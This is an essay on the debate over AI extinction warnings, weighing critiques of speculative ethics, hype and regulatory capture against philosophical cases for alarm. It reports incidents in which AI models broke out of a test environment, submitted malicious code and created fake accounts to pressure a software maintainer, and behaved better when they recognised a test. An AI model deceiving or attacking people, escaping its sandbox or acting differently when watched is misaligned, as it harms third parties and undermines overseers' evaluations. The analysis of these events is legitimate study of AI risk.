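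Nordmann doesn't quote anyone who made the accusation of murder, and in real debates people usually drop the "if" less noticeably. He gives the example of a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating. Patients could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 a few years later. The draft minutes included a remark that a similar rate of progress might bring the devices up to the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that no trend leads from spelling by concentrating to transmitting a thought. He was right about the difference. In 2023 teams at Stanford and at the University of California, San Francisco, reported implants that let paralysed people communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute by decoding attempted speech, not free-floating thoughts. But those speeds are around half that of conversation, so the workshop's guess was wrong by less than his tone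 suggested.

Nordmann thinks such arguments matter because ethical concern is scarce, as Pinker later said of worry. While ethicists worried about machines that read minds, surgeons were already putting electrodes into brains to treat tremor and depression. Switching these devices on or off can quickly change a patient's mood, and Nordmann thinks they deserved the attention more. He objects to presenting a thought experiment as foresight, but not to using far-fetched cases to think about human nature. Philosophers can take an evil demon or a brain in a vat seriously without believing in it.

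Global warming is his example of how to do it properly. People first asked whether the trend was real and whether they could stop it, rather than starting with an ethics for life in a submerged Netherlands. Warnings about AI can be judged the same way. A good one leads people to examine what present systems do, how fast they are improving and who is in charge of them, instead of taking superintelligence for granted and going straight to what it will want.

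Nordmann also criticised Bostrom for writing in 2006 that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rested on a big assumption that might well be false. Nordmann took him to be moving from "nobody can rule it out" to "everyone must take it seriously", and compared this with creationists demanding that biologists prove them wrong. Twenty years later, Bostrom's sentence looks like ordinary prudence. Nordmann might answer that he never claimed to know which futures would arrive. He says that one can recognise a reasonable extrapolation without judging how plausible it is, for example by seeing that it underlies research somebody is funding. But superintelligence now meets that standard, because some of the richest companies in the world say they are trying to build it.

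### Whether ethics can wait

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008. She argued that if ethicists may discuss only what is already here or plainly on its way, scientists will have no ethical guidance while they are deciding what to make, and some of the most important ethical projects will become impossible. She thought the issue of speculation was a distraction. In her view, ethicists should choose what to work on according to how much of value is at stake, and a very unlikely outcome may still be worth preparing for if it is terrible enough.

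Suppose one danger is certain to kill 500 people and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million. The second kills 1,000 people on average, so a government would be making a mistake if it ignored that danger as speculative. There is also reason to consider such dangers early. Early in a technology's life, it is easy to change course but hard to know what to change, and by the time the harm is plain, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology. Maslen, in *Speculating about technology in ethics*, agrees that ethicists are most useful when they consider a technology in advance, so that policy doesn't lag behind, but adds that there are limits to how far they can go.

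The problem is the source of the 1 in 1,000 figure. Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, calls an argument based only on "this could happen" a mere possibility argument, and points out that anyone can make an unlimited number of them. Almost any new drug might have a lethal side effect nobody foresaw. Almost any action, or its opposite, might start a quarrel that ends in war. Only some of these possibilities reach the public, and the selection will be lopsided if the passionate people are all on one side.

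Hansson accepts some arguments of this kind. If a visitor to a weapons factory picks up a new pistol, puts it to his head and proposes to pull the trigger for fun, "it may be loaded" is reason enough to stop him. In 1969, some people feared that a substance called polywater would convert all the water on Earth into more of itself. The chemistry was highly implausible, and researchers soon showed that polywater did not exist. In both cases the outcome would be awful and somebody can say "you can't be sure". But unlike the polywater fear, the warning about the pistol is supported by the common knowledge that pistols fire bullets and that factories may test them, and the visitor loses nothing by stopping.

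So Roache seems right that an argument isn't disqualified by being about the future, and Hansson right that the size of a possible disaster doesn't excuse anyone from giving grounds for taking it seriously. As a compromise for nanotechnology, the philosopher Armin Grunwald proposed keeping the far-off scenarios but calling the work "explorative philosophy", so that nobody mistakes it for advice on what to do next. That would suit academic discussion, but it is less useful to someone who thinks the danger is five years off and wants a law.

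### The argument reaches AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on existential risk, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* quotes the letter's most famous questions, including whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization". Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied within days. In their 2021 "Stochastic Parrots" paper, they had argued that ever larger language models reproduce prejudice and use a great deal of energy while only appearing to understand.

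In their statement, they agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as marking synthetic media so that people can recognise it, but objected that fear of imaginary "digital minds" overshadowed these. They said the letter left out several harms: companies exploit workers and take other people's writing and pictures to build their models, synthetic media pollutes public information, and power is concentrated in very few hands. They also denied that the race to build bigger systems was inevitable, with only its speed open to choice. Companies had chosen to race for profit, they argued, and could choose otherwise. Carrico had said much the same of progress in general.

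Bender restated the argument later that year in Scientific American, with the sociologist Alex Hanna. They accused corporate laboratories of using pseudoscientific reports to turn regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios, and called the term "existential risk" fearmongering. The journal *Nature* had already taken this side in a June 2023 editorial, which argued that talk of AI destroying humanity "plays into the tech companies' agenda" and gets in the way of regulating the harm AI is doing now. This is the standard distraction claim, that catastrophe narratives draw attention, money or regulation away from present harms. Researchers can measure whether this happens, but neither the statement nor the editorial did so.

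These critics object to dangers that depend on machines nobody has built, not to every future danger. Science News' *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous*, a review of a book by the science writer Adam Becker, lists global warming, inequality and potential nuclear war as the real challenges that science-fiction futures push aside. Nuclear war hasn't happened, and it could be as deadly as anything on an AI campaigner's list, but Becker can count it as real because the warheads exist. The critics' objection therefore gets weaker as the machines get closer to being built.

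#### The 2026 versions

The argument came back almost unchanged after Coxon's resignation. Lennard added that she finds the timing suspicious, since the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for a slowdown just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and classroom AI.

The timing of the calls is weak evidence, because they also followed a summer of security incidents and a resignation that neither company had planned. A real slowdown would also presumably reduce demand for new data centres, which is what Lennard's protesters want. Her argument is stronger against talk that doesn't lead to a slowdown.

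The science writer Philip Ball made a more careful case on the same day in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026). He accepts that Coxon and Hubinger meant what they said, and blames the journalists who did not challenge them. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to a recent break-in by an OpenAI model. Ball thinks the interviewer should have asked whether that was his only evidence. Nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had reached his estimate either. Meanwhile, Ball argues, fraud, sexual images of children, election deepfakes and copyright breaches need urgent laws.

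Ball's best point is about responsibility. Reporters wrote that the OpenAI model had "gone rogue", as if it were a criminal. An independent agency's report on the break-in described AI "agents" with "workstreams" and "coordinators", which could make a reader forget that a company had built the model, set up the test and failed to watch it. A month later, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argued that the real answer to the warnings concerns framing rather than probabilities. He thinks the industry has cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose creations no one else can understand, and has presented technical advance as a law of nature.

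He is right that this language lets companies off lightly, but describing what a model tends to do needn't excuse its maker. When a dog bites a child, the law can hold the owner responsible, and the neighbours still want to know what the dog is like. If anything, a company that knowingly builds a system with dangerous tendencies is more responsible than one whose system merely breaks.

### Who gets to speak, and with what powers

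Some critics worry more about what the public might permit than about what it ignores. One of them, Tom Hobson, works at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, so this criticism comes partly from inside the field. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) respond to the late Nathan Sears, an international relations scholar who wanted governments to treat humanity's survival as a security matter, much as they treat the survival of the state.

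Sears had borrowed from securitisation theory, which a group of scholars in Copenhagen developed in the 1990s. According to that theory, an issue becomes a security issue when a speaker persuades an audience that something they value is about to perish unless they accept exceptional measures. Security is therefore partly something people do with words, and it changes what a government may get away with. Hobson and Corry see three dangers in doing it on behalf of the whole species:

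- Someone has to define "humanity" and speak for it. In the past those who did so left out the people they called savages, and a single endangered humanity also hides the fact that some people cause far more of the danger than others and some are far more exposed to it.
- A threat is close and has an author, while a risk is only a condition that might lead to harm one day. If governments may use emergency measures against risks, the emergency need never end.
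- States would carry out the measures, with the habits and rivalries they have now. The result could be a "global security elite" that pursues its own interests in everyone's name.

Hobson and Corry's main example is Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis" of 2019. Bostrom supposed that some future invention might let a small group devastate civilisation, and asked what could reliably prevent it. His answer involved much stronger policing and global government, which they describe as "pervasive planetary surveillance". They cite Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who had criticised the paper on similar grounds. Bostrom's argument was conditional, and he did not say the invention was coming. But a minister who already wanted more surveillance could easily drop the condition and treat the invention as expected, which is the move Nordmann described.

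Warnings can also narrow the debate even when they give no one new powers. The *Nature* editorial complained that talk of extinction lets a small and fairly uniform group of executives and technologists dominate the debate about regulation. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, the bioethicist Nancy Jecker says this matters because most people in the industry needn't worry that a sexist algorithm will deny them a job or a loan. People who have never faced such a danger may sincerely consider it a low priority.

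Advocates can reply that most of them have never asked for emergency powers. The 2023 extinction statement contained no request for power of any kind. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, says that AI companies suggest coordinating to slow progress in their 2026 warnings. In their July letter, the employees asked for tools to slow development, and Sanders promised a bill, which legislators can debate, amend and repeal. Yudkowsky's proposal for airstrikes is an exception, though he meant them as a way to enforce an agreement between states.

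This is a good answer to the charge that advocates want a permanent emergency, but it deals less well with what enforcing their proposals would take. A permanent ban on AI smarter than humans, for instance, would have to cover every country with enough chips, and somebody would have to inspect the data centres. Ordinary politics has survived decades of inspections at nuclear plants, so enforcement need not lead to the outcome Hobson and Corry fear. But nuclear inspection also shows that a few powerful states write the rules and exempt themselves.

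Hobson and Corry offer no case in which a government has taken exceptional powers to prevent human extinction. The nearest example in the AI dispute of 2026 came from the Pentagon, whose technology chief dismisses extinction warnings. It used the language of national security in its dispute with Anthropic. Governments evidently don't need a catastrophe narrative to seek such powers.

### How hypothetical the dangers still are

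Much of this case depends on the claim that the machines people are warned about are imaginary. That was true in 2007, and in 2023 a machine that could break into other people's computers on its own could still fairly be called imaginary. By December 2026, the claim has to be divided into parts that are judged separately.

The OpenAI model that Coxon cited had got out of its test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who says the engineers had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. They could have switched it off at any time if they had been paying attention. Mitchell concludes that OpenAI lacked proper security.

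The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in July, which it analysed in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). During a test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Here too, the testers had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off.

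To check whether the model attacked because it took the scenario for a game, the institute replayed it and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often. When researchers asked it separately about such an attack, it often described the attack as harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also stated more often that they were being tested. This makes the improvement hard to interpret, because a model that behaves well because it has detected the test may not behave well elsewhere.

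These results show that a system has deceived a stranger and attacked his work in pursuit of a task, so this danger is no longer hypothetical. They also partly support the critics, because in both incidents people had removed the protections and left the connection open. Ball is right to ask about those people. The two readings are compatible and lead to much the same recommendation, that somebody outside the company should check the safeguards before the test begins.

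These incidents are still a long way from extinction. To be small versions of that catastrophe, later systems would have to behave this way with safeguards on, keep going when people tried to stop them, and gain some means of killing billions of people who would be fighting back. The July incident is evidence about the disposition to ignore other people's interests. It provides almost no evidence about the ability to survive a determined attempt at shutdown, and none about the means of killing. Someone who thought extinction very unlikely should probably think it somewhat less unlikely after the incident, which removed one possible reason for thinking it impossible.

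The other test came on 5 December with the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the weaknesses were real, previously unknown, and present in algorithms now in use. The companies said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected. Both brought forward their own move to those standards to the first half of 2027.

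Cryptography protects bank transfers, medical records and private messages, so everyone would count damage to it as a present harm. That harm would also come from the kind of ability that critics used to dismiss as science fiction. A regulator who had spent 2023 only on biased hiring software would have had no plan for it, which supports Roache, but one who had spent the year on human extinction might not have had one either. The models found the weaknesses during their developers' own tests, and the developers reported them, so the discovery is not evidence that AI wants to harm anyone.

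The companies' statement was about codes, not the end of the world, but it still affects who gets to speak. The companies told the American government first, named no algorithms and did not disclose their methods. They had a good reason, because publishing the details would help attackers before everyone else could change their systems. But the people whose money and messages depend on the result have to trust two companies and a few government agencies about how serious it is.

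## The case that extinction warnings serve the companies that issue them

Anthropic and OpenAI ask the public to take their word about dangers in machines that they also sell, so people naturally wonder what the companies gain by it. Many can't see what that might be. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, describes a flood of messages after she shared a sceptical thread about Coxon, some from readers who didn't understand why an industry would say it was working toward human extinction. Critics give three answers:

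- Warnings advertise the product. A machine that could end civilisation must be powerful enough to be worth buying or investing in. If this is the motive, companies should warn most when they need money, and people with nothing to sell should be calmer.
- Warnings draw scrutiny away from present harms. If this is the motive, companies should offer to accept rules about future dangers in return for lighter rules about the damage they do now.
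- Warnings lead to rules that shut out rivals, which is a form of regulatory capture, the shaping of rules by an industry for its own benefit. If this is the motive, companies should ask for rules that weigh more heavily on small competitors than on themselves.

### Danger as a selling point

Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for what he called, as quoted by Seymour in Jacobin, "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Vinsel was complaining about critics at least as much as about companies. In *Start Where the Pain Is*, the National Education Policy Center (NEPC) summarises a later essay in which he faults progressive academics who deplore the harm technology does and then study whichever invention is newest, even if hardly anyone uses it yet. On VICE's podcast about Vinsel's idea, *big tech wants you to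 think ai will kill us all*, the presenters admitted they were fond of criti-hype themselves.

Seymour doesn't think Coxon and Hubinger are lying, but he asks why a company would let a senior employee warn of extinction in public. Part of his answer is that a technology able to destroy everyone also looks worth a massive share of society's resources.

Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, makes the same argument about customers in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. If AI can wipe out civilisation, he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". He accepts that the risks may be real, but thinks the warnings work as advertising, "intentional or not", for two companies that were each planning to go public at a valuation of around a trillion dollars.

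Serazio's own research offers evidence on whether fear sells AI. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, and the themes he lists include empowerment and efficiency. The advertisements offer to organise a book club or write a child's fan letter. If fear sold the product, companies would presumably spend some of their advertising money on frightening people. Investors are a different audience, but companies have more direct ways to impress them too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion.

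The timing only partly fits the accusation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, while the company was preparing its share sale, and again on 30 November, when the shares were already trading. By then he no longer had an offering to promote, though he still had reason to care about the share price, which rose about 8 percent early that day.

The companies' conduct is harder to explain as advertising. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and put off training its next model for six weeks, which gives competitors time to catch up. A critic can reply that holding a model back is the best advertisement, because it makes people wonder what the model can do. But if releasing a model and holding it back both count as advertising, nothing the company does could be evidence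 for the accusation.

### A trade for present harms

The industry uses the threat of apocalypse to misdirect its opponents and regulators, according to Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026). Tenbarge thinks the companies would like people to overlook problems such as pollution, disinformation and software that makes fake nude pictures of real people.

Surveys and press counts could show whether public attention has moved. The motive is easier to examine, because Amodei has published what he wants. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), opens with a list of risks that includes losing control of AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. Tenbarge's examples are not on the list, which gives the critics some support, since those are harms for which people could already seek compensation from a company.

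But he doesn't ask for leniency in return. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as writing that new rules should not weaken existing liability, that companies should pay for harm they cause through carelessness, and that obeying an AI law should not protect them in court. People injured by a chatbot or an image generator would rely on that liability to seek compensation. A company using extinction warnings to escape responsibility for present harms would want to weaken it.

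Mowshowitz, a blogger who thinks Anthropic's safety standards are "woefully inadequate", is more willing to compromise. He agrees that Congress should leave the states free to pass stricter laws on the most advanced models. But he is open to federal law overriding state law on deepfakes, content labelling and child safety, which he calls ordinary regulatory questions. That might produce good national rules or leave people with less protection than their own state would have given them. Either way, an advocate can give present harms lower priority without owning shares in an AI company.

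### Rules that rivals can't afford

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines a law for companies that build the most advanced models. It would require them to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The law would let the government block training or a release. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would develop more advanced AI first.

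David Sacks called the plan obvious "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen quote him as arguing that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that these costs would be too high for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

The economics are sound, since a hypothetical $5 million audit would be a trivial expense for Anthropic but could put a start-up out of business. Whether this matters depends on who has to pay for the audit. Amodei describes rules for frontier companies, and a firm that can afford the chips for a frontier model can presumably afford an auditor. If Congress sets the threshold high enough, Sacks's small custom models would be exempt. Sacks has some reason to fear that Congress won't, because safety advocates have long worried about small models that anyone can download and strip of their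 safeguards.

Amodei's other requests don't look much like a bid for protection. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, while companies seeking protection usually prefer one weak national rule. A cynic could reply that a rich company can follow fifty sets of state rules more easily than poorer rivals can.

Even a fair rule might help whichever company is ahead. Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race, and if every company had to pause for the same number of days, the leader would keep its lead. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He probably meant to reassure companies that restraint wouldn't ruin them, but a slowdown on those terms could also leave the leading company's position intact.

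Parekh (2026), in *AI*, an investor's newsletter, notes that the waiting period Anthropic has adopted for itself is 14 days, far less than Amodei wants the law to require. A company that would gladly be careful if its competitors were careful too would behave this way, but so would one that wanted to hold back its competitors, so the short waiting period doesn't help to decide which motive Anthropic has.

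Critics who share this suspicion disagree about what to do. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse and wants regulation, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution. Both see regulatory capture as a reason to keep the companies from writing the rules. Sacks took a different view in September, in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. As the title suggests, he would leave safety to the developers, which puts the same companies in charge without any rules.

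#### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, hoping to represent subscribers across the country. Huamani (2026) describes their claim in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. On 12 September Amodei published his first essay, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. The plaintiffs call this an agreement among rivals to improve their products more slowly than they would under competition, so that customers get less for their money. They also see the July letter, in which employees described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, as an earlier step towards that agreement.

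According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs do not object to one company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety. So he accepts the warning but thinks the people giving it are the wrong ones to act on it.

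None of the four companies had commented on the suit by the next day, but two of their leaders had already addressed the legal problem. Amodei had asked the government to mediate between the laboratories, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. Altman's answer is riskier, because a court could take it as willingness to go ahead without permission.

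Public agreement with an essay is weak evidence of a conspiracy. The plaintiffs would accept a company slowing down on its own, but the employees had said that competition makes this very hard. It is still reasonable to suspect a conspiracy, because the race is extremely expensive and any company in it would save money if the others agreed to spend less. Antitrust law exists because competitors like such agreements and can usually find a respectable reason for them.

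The suit is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the warnings are a sales pitch. The subscribers have a case only if the slowdown is real, and a company that just wants to advertise has no need to slow down.

### Alexander's reply

Alexander answered all these accusations on 15 October in "AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot". He calls them "clearly false" and gives three reasons.

One objection is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. Alexander cites a 2024 survey in which over half of some 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10 percent or more. He also cites Hinton, Bengio and people who made sacrifices to leave the industry. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Yann LeCun, who shared the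 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and so would have the same commercial motive to warn of extinction, but he says he isn't worried.

This is strong evidence that the companies didn't invent the fear. But some of the witnesses are less independent than Alexander suggests. He says neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but by his own account Hinton had to leave Google before starting to campaign. Karpf (2026) objects in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* that practically everyone in AI safety also belongs to the Rationalists, an intellectual movement that grew up around blogs by Yudkowsky and others. If people learned to fear AI from the same few writers, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently. The objection applies much less to the academics in the survey.

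Alexander's next reason is that the leaders gave these warnings before they had companies. His best evidence concerns Amodei, who took part in a long debate with Yudkowsky and others about the danger in October 2013, before he worked in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei told an interviewer he hoped to get competing laboratories to cooperate on safety. He also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories to avert an arms race. By Hedley's account, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, didn't see how this would help the company beat its competitors, and kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

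That history makes it hard to believe that Amodei made up his fears to sell shares in 2026, but it gives more reason to doubt Brockman. On 30 November 2026, Brockman and Altman published their own memo calling for shared limits on how far a superintelligence may surpass human beings. Brockman may have changed his mind as the models improved, as many people did, or he may have found that the warning had become useful. Evidence that Amodei is sincere can't settle which, and both critics and defenders would do better to consider each person's motives separately.

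Alexander's last reason is that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". The autumn's events mostly support him. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes the industry's warnings as meeting "political intransigence" in Washington. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that by October AI's leaders were becoming a "monumental political liability" there. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September to police themselves, but eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay Congress had passed no new law, so the companies had no new regulator to capture.

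But companies do adopt bad plans, so a plan's stupidity is only moderate evidence that nobody adopted it. A warning might also persuade investors even if it fails to persuade senators. Alexander's three reasons together still make a deliberate plot very unlikely, but most of the better critics never alleged one.

### Useful without a plot

Two days after Coxon's thread, Karpf wrote that the warnings were not just marketing and that the people giving them believed what they said. He added that this was no reason for anyone else to believe them. Seymour also accepts that the people giving the warnings are sincere, and Ball, in Prospect, thinks the industry has come to believe its own myth.

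Seymour explains how sincere fear can be good for business. As Coxon said of his colleagues at Anthropic, people who fear the technology they are building continue because they think less careful people would otherwise build it first. By this reasoning, the greater the danger, the more important it is for the careful company to win, which takes money, chips and customers.

Amodei says something close to this. He calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company shows that careful practices are possible and competitors copy them. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he concedes that the strategy works better for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. He also writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice. A reputation for caution therefore attracts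 talented staff, a commercial advantage even if nobody adopted the caution for that purpose.

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, brings the same objection against Alexander himself. In *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), Alexander, a member of the AI safety community, says that a worldwide pause would offer the best chance of survival. If nobody can get one, he wants safety-minded companies to get as far ahead as possible, then stop just short of superintelligence and use their lead to research how to control it. He therefore opposes the idea that worried employees must resign. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) compares this plan with an openly domineering one from an American entrepreneur and says they are much the same, because in both the good people build powerful AI as fast as they can before the bad people do.

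Buterin slightly overstates the likeness between Alexander's plan and a conqueror's, since the companies in Alexander's plan are supposed to stop near the end. Until then, an observer couldn't tell the two plans apart. Alexander doesn't need a financial interest to have a stake in the argument, because if the public decided that Anthropic's warnings were a trick, his fallback would lose the company it most depends on.

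Selection also influences who runs AI companies. Suppose a hundred people conclude that AI might kill everyone. Some decide that nobody should build it, and become campaigners or take up another line of work. Others decide they had better build it first. Only the second group ends up running AI companies, so the leaders will tend to be people who sincerely hold a version of the fear that permits building. This would account for everything Alexander reports about Amodei's past. It would also mean that the best-funded version of the warning is the one in which AI development should continue, with precautions.

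Critics can make this structural case without knowing anyone's motives, but it has limits. The most widely read warning of 2026 came from a man who had resigned and accused both his employers of recklessness, which would be surprising if commercial usefulness decided which warnings people heard. Incentives can also have effects that no company wants. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), by Matthew Petti, blames the fear of superintelligence for making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands. If he is right, that is a good argument against particular policies, whether or not the companies involved made money.

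### Who pays for the scepticism

The people who ask what AI companies gain from alarm have interests too. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) examines the sudden wave of attacks on safety advocates after Coxon resigned. Tyler Johnston is hardly neutral, because he founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that presses AI companies to keep their safety promises.

With the help of AI tools, Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts from X, identified dozens of accounts promoting the attacks, and sorted their posts into nine themes. Some posts called effective altruism a "doomer cult", some tied AI safety to the "woke left", and some attacked METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. All nine themes predated Coxon's thread but rose sharply right after it. Johnston traces much of the activity to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the podcast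 *All-In* and three political groups (Leading The Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance For The Future). He also found active critics with no known ties to the industry, including a few on the left, and concedes that many groups spreading the warnings are well funded themselves.

His counts show who was posting and when, but not whether anyone organised it, because a famous resignation would also make independent critics post at the same time. He also chose accounts that were already pushing the attacks, so he can't say what share of sceptics in general have ties to the industry. Thayer's inference from the accounts that first spread Coxon's thread has the same weakness, and a reader who accepts one of these arguments should be ready to accept the other. Sacks, a host of *All-In*, gave a plainer explanation of the hostility when he told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".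 Both he and Amodei, who takes the opposite view, may well be sincere.

The AI industry has funded both sides of the fight over regulation. Leading The Future, which opposes strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who later signed a call for limits on superintelligence. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. These facts don't fit the claim that "the industry" wants regulation, or the claim that it wants none. More likely, companies disagree about which rules would suit them, and some executives prefer to keep both options open.

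### What a motive can show

C. S. Lewis complained that people no longer proved their opponents wrong before explaining how those opponents had come to be so silly. Both sides do this in much of the dispute over extinction warnings. A motive can explain why someone keeps repeating a mistaken claim, but somebody must first show that the claim is mistaken.

Seymour argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat has, and that people who talk of a machine scheming to survive mistake a pattern in its behaviour for a real cause. This is an argument about machines, and it deserves an answer whoever makes it. But it probably proves less than he needs, since a heat-seeking missile has no inner life either and a pilot still has to evade it. A day after publishing his article, Jacobin ran a reply from the left, *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), in which Leigh Phillips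 wants unions and the state to confront the dangers together instead of dismissing them as hype.

Suspicion is more useful when it leads people to inspect something specific. Someone who suspects regulatory capture can check which companies fall below the bill's threshold. Someone who suspects a sales pitch can compare what a company tells voters about its models with what it tells investors. Amodei has promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and gives METR as an example. People who think the company is inventing dangers have the most reason to want those evaluators there, and to ask who chooses them, who pays them and what they are free to publish.

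## The case for sounding the alarm

Conclusive proof that a catastrophe will cause human extinction would come only when no one was left to act on it. Anyone who warns of extinction must therefore rely on incomplete evidence, and needs a better reason than fear for giving the warning. Philosophers were working on such reasons long before language models existed.

### Fear as a guide

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave the best-known reason for sounding the alarm in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He argued that older moral rules dealt with neighbours and contemporaries because nobody could do much to people living centuries later. Modern technology can change the conditions of life for all future generations, and this power has grown faster than the ability to foresee its results. People therefore have to act on guesses, and they need a rule for choosing which ones.

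Jonas's rule is to give more weight to a prophecy of doom than to a prophecy of bliss. His practical reasons are that a big gamble with something complicated can go wrong in many ways and right in only a few, and that a technology is hard to withdraw once it has spread. But his main reason is moral. A man may bet his own savings on a chance of getting rich, but he has no right to bet what belongs to others, and the survival of humanity belongs to everyone, including people not yet born. Jonas allows a leader to risk everything to avert a supreme evil, but never just to make a tolerable life better.

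Jonas wants people to use fear to find out what they value, since hardly anyone thinks about health until they are ill. A distant catastrophe doesn't frighten people by itself, so he says they have a duty to imagine it and a further duty to let themselves be moved by what they imagine. Pinker complains that vivid pictures make people overrate exotic dangers, while Jonas thinks people would underrate remote ones without such pictures. Both could be right about different dangers, since films have portrayed some more vividly than others.

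The main difficulty is that both sides usually prophesy doom. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence predict that building it will kill everyone. The worried staff at Anthropic, as Coxon described them, predict that somebody more reckless will build it if they stop. Others fear that humanity will face its next great pandemic without the medicines AI might have found. Jonas's rule doesn't rank these fears, and a company could invoke his exception for averting a supreme evil to justify racing as easily as a government could to justify bombing a data centre. The rule does exclude the argument that cures and wealth justify taking some risk of extinction on everyone's behalf.

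The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy built on Jonas in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), and English writers usually call his position "enlightened doomsaying". He thinks ignorance is seldom the obstacle, because people often know about a danger and don't believe what they know. He cites Henri Bergson, who recalled that before August 1914 a war with Germany had seemed both probable and impossible. Dupuy's argument has these steps:

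- People usually picture the future as a set of branches and expect to choose among them.
- A catastrophe they mean to avoid lies on a branch they don't expect to take, so it never feels real enough to make them pay for avoiding it.
- They should instead regard the future as fixed, with the catastrophe in it, and reason back from there to the present.
- People who saw the catastrophe as their destiny would finally do what it takes to prevent it.

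If people prevent a catastrophe by believing it is their destiny, it was never their destiny, and anyone who sees this in advance will find it hard to hold that belief. Dupuy knows this and answers with the example of nuclear deterrence. In his view, decades of near misses kept governments careful by showing that an accident could start a nuclear war at any time. The catastrophe must therefore always keep some small, unknown weight in the future.

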